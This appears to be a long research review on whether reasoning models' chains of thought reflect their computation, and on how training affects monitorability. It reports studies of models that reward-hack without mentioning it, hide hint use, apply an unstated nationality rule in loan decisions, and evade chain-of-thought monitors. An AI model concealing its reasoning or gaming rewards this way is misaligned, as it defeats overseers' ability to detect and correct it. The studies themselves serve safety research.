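Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point of settling with a version of the cutting test. They forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the largest single rise in the model's confidence, which was typically 4.6 times the next largest in one of their models. This table compares how much of the chain came after the answer had settled in the two studies:

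| Model | Questions | When the answer counts as settled | Share of tokens after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | Probe is 95% confident | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | Probe is 80% confident | 50% |
| gemma-4-26B | Mathematics, logic and science | Largest rise in confidence | 77–87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | The same | Largest rise in confidence | 32–57% |

Stopping R1 at these points and taking the probe's answer kept 97 per cent of R1's accuracy on both sets of questions. The lower threshold on GPQA-Diamond makes the gap between easy and hard questions look smaller than it is.

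Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. The disagreement may arise because Scalena's group excluded every chain where the model could answer correctly without writing one. This removed many of the easy cases in which R1's answer was readable from the start.

The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on competition mathematics, either before or after the point where the model settled on its answer. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers, the answer stayed the same 61 per cent of the time if the changes came before that point and 95 per cent if they came after. With half altered, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. The later text therefore matters much less, although altering it at the higher rate still changed more than a quarter of the answers. When the researchers altered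 the earlier text, they also removed everything after the altered part, which probably widened the gap because the model had no intact text to recover from.

### A readable answer may be only a guess

When a probe reads an answer early in the chain, the model may still be checking that answer, like the second model in the invented example. If the probe is well calibrated, a reading of 0.70 means that about 30 in 100 such chains will end with a different answer. Boppana and colleagues found that their probes were well calibrated, so after a moderately confident reading there is still a real chance that the reasoning will change the answer. Even a model that is nearly certain may be right to check an answer that matters, and the check isn't a rationalisation if finding an error would have changed the answer.

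The probe may also be predicting an answer that the model hasn't reached. On a recall question, the activations could contain the relevant fact before the model has used it to choose an option. A probe trained on thousands of questions might learn to predict the option from that fact.

Near the end of a chain, a probe that seems to detect the final answer may instead be detecting the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* used puzzles where the model considers several candidates in writing, and applied two probes just before the model first named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 97 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent by chance. The other identified the final answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to the 19 per cent expected by chance. When the model reached its conclusion, probing identified the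 final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, but 86 per cent of the time one token before.

This doesn't explain away the results on MMLU. The same researchers tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning mode on, using a probe that could draw on the whole chain so far. The final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task, probe and positions all changed between the two experiments, so the researchers can't say which change reversed the result.

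Changing the early answer is a better test than reading it, because if the steps then change to suit the new answer, the answer was shaping them, as in Haiku's cosine problem. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction for that decision reversed it in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, so in some settings the early signal had little effect on what the model eventually did. When the decision did change, the chain of thought often justified the new one. This is the closest evidence that reasoning models also put conclusions before reasons, though it concerns a choice between two actions rather than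 a calculation.

### Whether backtracking is real

Reasoning models often write "wait" after reaching an answer, as if they had noticed a problem. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted how often the answer then changes. They examined chains from three 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of questions, and marked every sentence in which the model reached an answer and could have stopped. Between 84 and 89 per cent of the chains contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times on average. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm".

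Most of this backtracking therefore ended where it began. It could still reflect real uncertainty, and Cheng and colleagues tested this by looking for a confidence direction. After each proposal, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings:

v = mean(h | high confidence) − mean(h | low confidence)

In Qwen 3 32B, adding v after a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 0.22, and subtracting it raised that probability by 0.42. Over whole chains from the three models, adding v led to about four fewer proposals and 1,300 fewer tokens, while subtracting it led to nearly five more proposals and up to 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little either way. So whether a model writes "wait" depends on something inside it that also affects its confidence ratings. A second direction, built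 from the difference between final and earlier proposals, changed backtracking just as well but had much less effect on the confidence ratings, which suggests that v captures more than a habit of writing "wait". The ratings predicted stopping only weakly, with a correlation of 0.15.

Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations together made up 2.0 per cent of steps in R1's MMLU chains when their answer probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent otherwise. They write in their abstract that such steps appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but this roughly twofold difference does not support so strong a claim. Harder questions could also produce both more doubt and more backtracking without either causing the other.

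The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also depended heavily on the chosen window and threshold. A written "wait" may follow a change that has already happened inside the model, or it may help cause one.

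The word "wait" has several uses, which is part of the difficulty. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the largest jump in the right answer's probability from one that comes after. The earlier kind more often introduces a new line of thought, while the later kind tends to recheck a decision the model has already made. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found that features just before the word influence what follows it. Depending on the feature, the model may start again, recall a fact, express doubt or double-check.

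A model can also change its answer without putting the change into words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons in vectors instead of text. On 32 per cent of multiple-choice questions, one answer led for at least three steps before another replaced it and became the final answer. In 72 per cent of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Accuracy was 34 per cent higher on the questions where the model changed its answer, and about half of the changes ended on the right option. Those questions may have differed in other ways, so the changes may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

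### Order among steps without words

A numbered list of vectors has an order too, but later steps may not depend on the ones just before them. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested this in models that take six latent steps. Some used Coconut, and others used CODI, a method that trains the vectors to match the activations of a model writing out its steps. The researchers replaced the vector at step t with zeros and measured the effect at a later step s:

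W(t, s) = average of D_KL[ p_s(unchanged) ‖ p_s(step t replaced) ]

Here p_s is the model's probability distribution when it has to produce the correct answer from step s. A large W(1, 2) means that the first step strongly affects the second. If W(1, 6) is large and the values in between are small, the first step strongly affects the sixth but has little effect on the steps between them.

On school mathematics problems, each step in a written chain mainly affected the next, so the order of the steps was close to the order of influence. In the latent chains, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went from an early step directly to the last. The position of a latent step is therefore a poor guide to how the model uses it. Li and colleagues also found that the output could favour an answer early while the vectors still held rival answers, which is another reason not to treat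 a readable answer as a final decision.

Substituting zeros can itself disrupt a model, however. In Kshirsagar's chess experiment, zeros ruined performance even though random vectors did no harm, so some of the skipping here may come from that disruption. The written chains also came from models with at most four billion parameters that had learned from example solutions. Long chains from reinforcement-trained models, which include restarts and repeated checks, may be less orderly.

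## What reinforcement training changes

Researchers also run the same tests on one model at several points in its training to learn which of its behaviors came from reinforcement training. Testing only the finished model can't show this, because if its chain of thought leaves out a hint, it might have done so just as often before reinforcement training.

### Checkpoints and a control

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, as they train it. A researcher tests one checkpoint from before reinforcement training, several from during it and one from the end, using the same questions, settings and judge for each. The researcher also trains a control from the same starting model, with the same questions and reward but a prompt that makes it answer immediately. The control shows how much the model could have learned without writing a chain of thought.

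Here are invented results for three tasks. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer changes when the chain of thought is cut short.

| Task | CIR, before → after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, with chain | Accuracy of the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 → 0.04 | 30% | 70% | 71% | The model learned the task and the chain is incidental |
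| B | 0.20 → 0.45 | 10% | 75% | 25% | The model came to depend on its text |
| C | 0.30 → 0.05 | 30% | 70% | 40% | Writing helped the model learn, and then it no longer needed to write |

Tasks A and C look alike without the control, since accuracy rises by 40 points in both while CIR falls close to zero.

Training can change which cues a model follows as well as what it writes about them, so the hint test should also compare mention rates only on questions where the model follows the cue both before and after training. Suppose a model follows a cue on 50 questions before training and mentions it on 20 of them, or 40 per cent. After training, it follows the cue on 200 questions and mentions it on 60, or 30 per cent. The rate has fallen, but the model may still mention the cue just as often on the original 50 questions.

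### Forty puzzle tasks

Yu and colleagues used this design on ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 puzzle tasks whose answers a program can check. They picked 40 tasks, most of which Qwen2.5-3B could solve some of the time, and trained the model on each by outcome reward. Before this training, the model could follow instructions but had not had this kind of reinforcement training. They repeated the work with the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models and with Llama3.2-3B, but the counts below are for Qwen2.5-3B.

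CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which measures whether a second model can get the answer from the chain alone, fell on 17. Tasks that started with higher scores tended to end with higher ones, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. So outcome reward mostly built on existing links between the text and the answer.

In a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the final intersection, and both scores rose. In a task that required applying a list of operations to a matrix, both scores fell even though the model became more accurate, as its chains of thought shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the question.

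Gains in accuracy were a poor predictor of these changes. They correlated significantly with the change in SR (0.57) but not with the change in CIR (0.17). Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63 per cent of the other tasks.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these puzzles without written reasoning, and their control supports this. The model trained to write chains was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly on tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on the other tasks.

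Checks that a model adds after settling on its answer could lower CIR, but they probably don't explain these results, because chains that grew longer during training tended to gain on both scores. A better reason for caution is that many of the falls started from a low level. On eight of the weakest tasks, CIR went from about 0.1 to 0.05, so there was little dependence on the text to lose. The results show that a small model can get better at a puzzle without coming to rely on its chain, but not that reinforcement training breaks a strong reliance that already exists.

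### A rule the model learns but doesn't write down

Yu and colleagues didn't know what rule their models had learned in place of the written steps. The preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?* avoids this problem because the researchers chose the rule in advance. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented loan applications and rewarded it for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American. They prompted the model to explain its reasoning and then judge whether the applicant was likely to repay.

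The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8 per cent of responses before training and 43.9 per cent after, mostly where the model was restating the application.

The model's reasoning changed to suit its decision. The researchers gave it two loan applications that differed only in nationality, both from a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model recommended the loan for the Canadian, calling the deficit a minor concern. It rejected the American, treating the same deficit as a sign of financial strain and adding that he might soon retire.

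The model's recommendations did depend on these chains. The researchers took 1,200 chains that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, left the chain as it was and asked for the recommendation again. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality had therefore affected the recommendations mostly by changing the argument in the chain. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern in thyroid diagnoses, but in the loan study the influence came from reinforcement training, and the researchers knew exactly what it was.

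They also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and income. Training changed how often the model gave the deciding attribute as a reason, but only slightly and not always in the same direction. The direction depended on the model's behaviour before training, which the researchers measured with the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables. Take 100 invented responses from the untrained model:

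| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the attribute as a reason | 15 | 5 |
| Doesn't | 35 | 45 |

φ = (15 × 45 − 5 × 35) / √(20 × 80 × 50 × 50) = 500 / 2,000 = 0.25

After training, the model tended to give the attribute as a reason more often where φ was positive and less often where it was negative. This is expected from GRPO, which makes every token in a successful chain more likely, including a stated reason that is only correlated with success. If the model never gives nationality as a reason, GRPO has no such statement to reinforce. Once the model is right almost every time, the chains in a group usually all earn the same reward, so training largely stops changing the text, whether or not the stated reasons reflect the rule.

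The study used one chat model, which may have learned earlier not to justify decisions by nationality or gender. Reasoning models might cite these factors more openly. The judge, GPT-4o mini, read one chain at a time, so it couldn't detect that the model treated the same deficit as trivial in one case and serious in another. A person comparing pairs of applications would quickly notice this inconsistency.

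Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that training with outcome reward made models mention hints more often, but only up to a point. In a second training experiment, models could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it, which researchers call reward hacking. The models learned the hacks but rarely mentioned them in their chains of thought.

*Do models say what they learn?* summarises work by Baker and colleagues (2025) that found nearly the opposite. When advanced reasoning models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks, they typically described the exploit in their chains of thought. The difficulty of the hack may explain the difference. A model can map "Canadian" to "approve" in a single pass, but getting a faulty program past its tests usually takes planning, and a model that plans in writing will leave a record. Varying the difficulty of the hack while holding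 the model and training fixed would test this explanation directly, but no one has done so.

### Looking inside a model trained to keep silent

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to use answer hints without mentioning them while writing plausible reasoning. They wanted to look for traces of this training inside the model. It answers 98 per cent of questions correctly with a hint and 38 per cent without one, and it never mentions the hint. Because they trained the model to hide its use of hints, this is no evidence of how often models learn to do so without being trained to.

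They examined the reinforcement-trained Gemma with cross-layer transcoders, the kind of replacement network that Lindsey and colleagues used for their attribution graphs. Other researchers had trained these transcoders on the original Gemma, so they should reproduce computation that the two models share and fail on computation that the original didn't do. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were active on every prompt tested but never in the original model.

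Singhal and Kumar compared the pattern of failures with correct hints and with wrong ones, and found a correlation of 0.971. This doesn't prove their claim that the new computation conceals hints whatever their content, because the patterns would also match if most of that computation had nothing to do with hints. Their last result suggests that most of it didn't. The part of the change specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total, and the transcoders couldn't separate it from harmless changes such as a new answer format. The method can show roughly where training altered a model, but it doesn't yet show whether the change makes the model leave things out. A more direct test would be to remove the two features and see whether the model starts to mention hints.

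### Rewarding or penalising the text

So far the reward has depended on the answer. If the reward also depends on the text, training can change what the model writes without changing what it does. Suppose four chains for the running sum all take 49 from a note with the answer key, two of them say so, and a grader deducts half a point for saying so (all figures are invented):

| Chain | Mentions the key | Reward for the answer | Advantage | Reward with the penalty | Advantage |
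|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| D | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The model learns nothing from this group unless the penalty is applied. The penalty discourages it from mentioning the key, but copying from the key still earns full reward. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A small penalty has much less effect in groups where some answers are wrong, because the differences in the main reward are then much larger than the penalty.

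When Baker and colleagues made a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought part of the reward, training sometimes produced a model that still exploited the tasks but no longer described doing so there.

Google has since reported figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes them from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. As training on the chain of thought went on, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent in relative terms, while words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the chain, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Grading the chain therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though the evidence comes from a single pair of runs.

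Developers can also grade chains by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that the language models grading some of its training runs could read the chains of thought. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the same mistake, exposing the chains of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8 per cent of training episodes.

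OpenAI gave two main reasons for thinking that the damage was small. Seeing the chain made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and its monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and measures how well a second model can detect a given property of the first model's behaviour from its output:

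score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80 of 100 bad cases and clears 90 of 100 good ones scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. A high score requires only that the chain contain enough for the monitor to get the verdict right, even if the chain doesn't represent the model's computation. Guan and colleagues also applied direct pressure to chains in training, and their tests detected the resulting loss, so the tests would probably have detected a large effect on the released models too.

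Redwood Research agreed that the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the concern the news would otherwise have raised, but described a problem the evidence could miss. If a model referred to a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of its chains and the grader marked down only those, neither the grader's average score nor the monitorability score would change much. Over a long training run, however, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader saw 1.5 per cent of the samples, so it would mark down about 15 samples in a million. (The review gives ten times that number, apparently by mistake.) A frontier training run may be large enough for even that to matter. Redwood put the chance that the accident had made the models hide such goals at perhaps 3 per cent.

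OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a chain. All but one graded more samples than any of the released models had seen graded, without changing the properties that the researchers tracked, such as how confident the chain sounds. Redwood replied that other properties, such as a habit that appears in one chain in a thousand, may change faster than a general tone does.

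Training may shape a model's chains of thought even if the company never grades them. The same weights produce the chain and the response, so rewarding a polished response can make the chain more polished too. Redwood calls this spillover and thinks it may matter more than the accidental grading of chains. Training on text written by earlier models can also pass on those models' habits.

### How far a model can shape its own chain

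If a model can change how it writes its reasoning when asked, and still solve the problem, then its wording is only loosely tied to its computation. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models can do this on more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid a certain word. Current frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

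The models had usually understood what OpenAI wanted. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes GPT-5.2 noticing that it had written the forbidden word "XOR" and then using it four more times. The same report gives success rates of 37.8 to 69.3 per cent for similar instructions about the final output. The top score for chains of thought was 36.1 per cent, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model is older, which may be why OpenAI's highest figure for current models is lower.

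Reinforcement training appeared to reduce this control. OpenAI tracked an open 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, through its training, and the model's score fell by more than a factor of ten. Longer reasoning also lowered scores, while larger models scored somewhat higher.

By contrast, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that reinforcement training can increase control over the chain, as can training on text generated by other models. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, their study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

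The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. If a run rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems, it doesn't reward following instructions about style, so that ability may decay. Training on many kinds of instruction might strengthen it, even if none of them concern the chain of thought. This is a guess, and testing it would require two runs from the same starting model that differ only in their mix of tasks.

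The scores of OpenAI's models have risen steeply. The first two figures below come from The Decoder, and the others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) by way of Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*:

| Model | Length of chain | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
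| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first two rows are for longer chains, so they aren't comparable with the rest. Length matters because one sentence that breaks the instruction can make the whole chain fail. If every sentence has to comply, and each does so independently with probability q, a chain of n sentences passes with probability qⁿ. With 50 sentences, pass rates of 1.7, 16.1 and 60.9 per cent would correspond to q of about 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99. Most of the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra could therefore come from a fairly small improvement in how reliably the model follows an instruction in each sentence.

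The figures also can't show that reinforcement training caused the rise, because the models may differ in pretraining, architecture and data. The trend isn't uniform, either. Cheng reports that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had stronger control than any current model, although it came out before the test existed.

A model's ability to write its chain of thought in lower case when told to is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the chain can represent the computation just as well without capitals. Solving a genetics problem when told not to write "chromosome" is more relevant, because it would mean the model can use the concept without naming it. A researcher could use the Jacobian lens to check whether "chromosome" is still active while the model avoids the word, and swap the concept to see whether the answer depends on it.

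Low control doesn't make a chain of thought faithful either, because a model that can't change its wording on request can still leave things out by habit, as the loan model did. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest control score in the March study, 0.1 per cent, yet it left out most of the cues it used in Chen and colleagues' hint test.

A model that can control its chain of thought can't necessarily hide its reasoning. In some of the November tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor, Inc. Russia reports. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors, but largely in tests where researchers had told it to. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and states that the risk may mostly be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the view that a model still has to use the text as working memory on hard problems. Models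 may be getting better at evasion, though. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes that model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests.

### Needing the text less

How much of a problem counts as hard depends on what the model can do without writing. Pachocki and colleagues found that this no-CoT capability improves as the base model's perplexity falls, and with some changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

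perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The base model is the model after pretraining on text and before reinforcement training, so this part of the trend doesn't come from reinforcement at all.

The architectural effect is simpler to explain. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can compute between one written token and the next. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture to let models compute for longer before each token of the chain. If the extra computation is sequential, the model can do more steps between tokens. It might then need to write only ten intermediate results for a sum with fifty nested brackets, where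 it used to need thirty. Even if all ten were accurate, the chain would show less of the calculation.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed in December 2026 that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally without it appearing in the chain, and added that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain better than earlier models. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and he compared that loss with scores on a general capability index:

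| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, but o1, a reasoning model, scores much higher. Reinforcement training can therefore add a lot of capability that pretraining loss doesn't measure. If capability without a chain of thought follows pretraining loss, GPT-4.5 should outperform o3 when neither can write one, even though o3 is more capable overall. This would be worth testing because it would distinguish the ability a model gains in pretraining from the ability it gains by writing out its reasoning.

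The separation can't be complete, because Yu and colleagues' control models got better at their puzzles through reinforcement training without writing a chain of thought. Training on a task can improve how well a model does it without a chain, even if the base model stays the same. Researchers therefore have to repeat the direct-answer test at each checkpoint.

A year earlier, Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement training didn't materially lower monitorability in the frontier models of the time, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. They also showed that a developer can often get similar performance and a more informative chain from a smaller model that writes more, though this costs more to run. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable, but they base this on no-CoT capability and control, which they call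 imperfect proxies.

### Training the text to match the answer

Since outcome reward doesn't tie the text to the answer, developers can try to do it deliberately. Yu and colleagues tested two methods. The first was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement training began. They chose eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write out its reasoning as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning without the final answers, to teach it a way of working instead of the solutions. These are approximate scores at the end of the reinforcement training that followed:

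| Examples used | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent without any examples and reached roughly 50 to 63 per cent with the larger sets of examples. In the matrix task, the model now wrote out the matrix after each operation. These steps are probably part of the computation, since accuracy improved along with the two scores. The examples may have shown the model a method it hadn't found by trial and error.

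The second method needs no examples. Yu and colleagues added one of the two scores to the reward:

reward = outcome + α·SR  or  reward = outcome + β·CIR

Adding either CIR or SR to the reward, by setting α or β to 1, raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. The gains in SR remained under a stricter version of the score, so the model wasn't just copying the question into its chain. To save computation, the researchers cut each chain at only ten points when calculating CIR.

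However, neither reward measures whether the text accurately describes the model's computation. In the earlier four-token CIR example, the score would rise from 0.36 to about 0.47 if the model's confidence in 49 stayed at 0.10 for one more token. CIR therefore favours a model that becomes confident late, whether or not it uses the steps it writes. It also discourages checking, because checks written after the answer has settled lower the score. SR has a similar gap because it rewards text from which another model can get the answer, which could include a persuasive argument that the original model didn't use.

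The loan model's chain for the Canadian applicant argues for approval, so another model could easily predict the decision from it. The decision also depends on the chain, since it usually stayed the same when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality but kept the chain's text. The chain would probably do well on both scores, but it omits the applicant's nationality, the only fact that decided the case. A reward based on these scores would not train the model to include it.

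The same objection applies to Jia and colleagues' training method, which discourages the model from answering directly from the question. More of the question's influence on the answer must then pass through the chain of thought, but a bias can still affect the answer through the chain without being stated in it.

A test that played no part in training would give better evidence. A researcher could give a model trained with a CIR or SR reward a kind of cue it had never seen, and check whether it mentions the cue more often than a model trained on outcome reward alone. The researcher could also change one number in a written matrix to see whether the error carries through to the answer, then change the matching concept inside the model without changing the text. If the model follows the text every time but mentions new cues no more often, training has made its chains better predictors of its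 answers without making them more complete accounts of what produced those answers.
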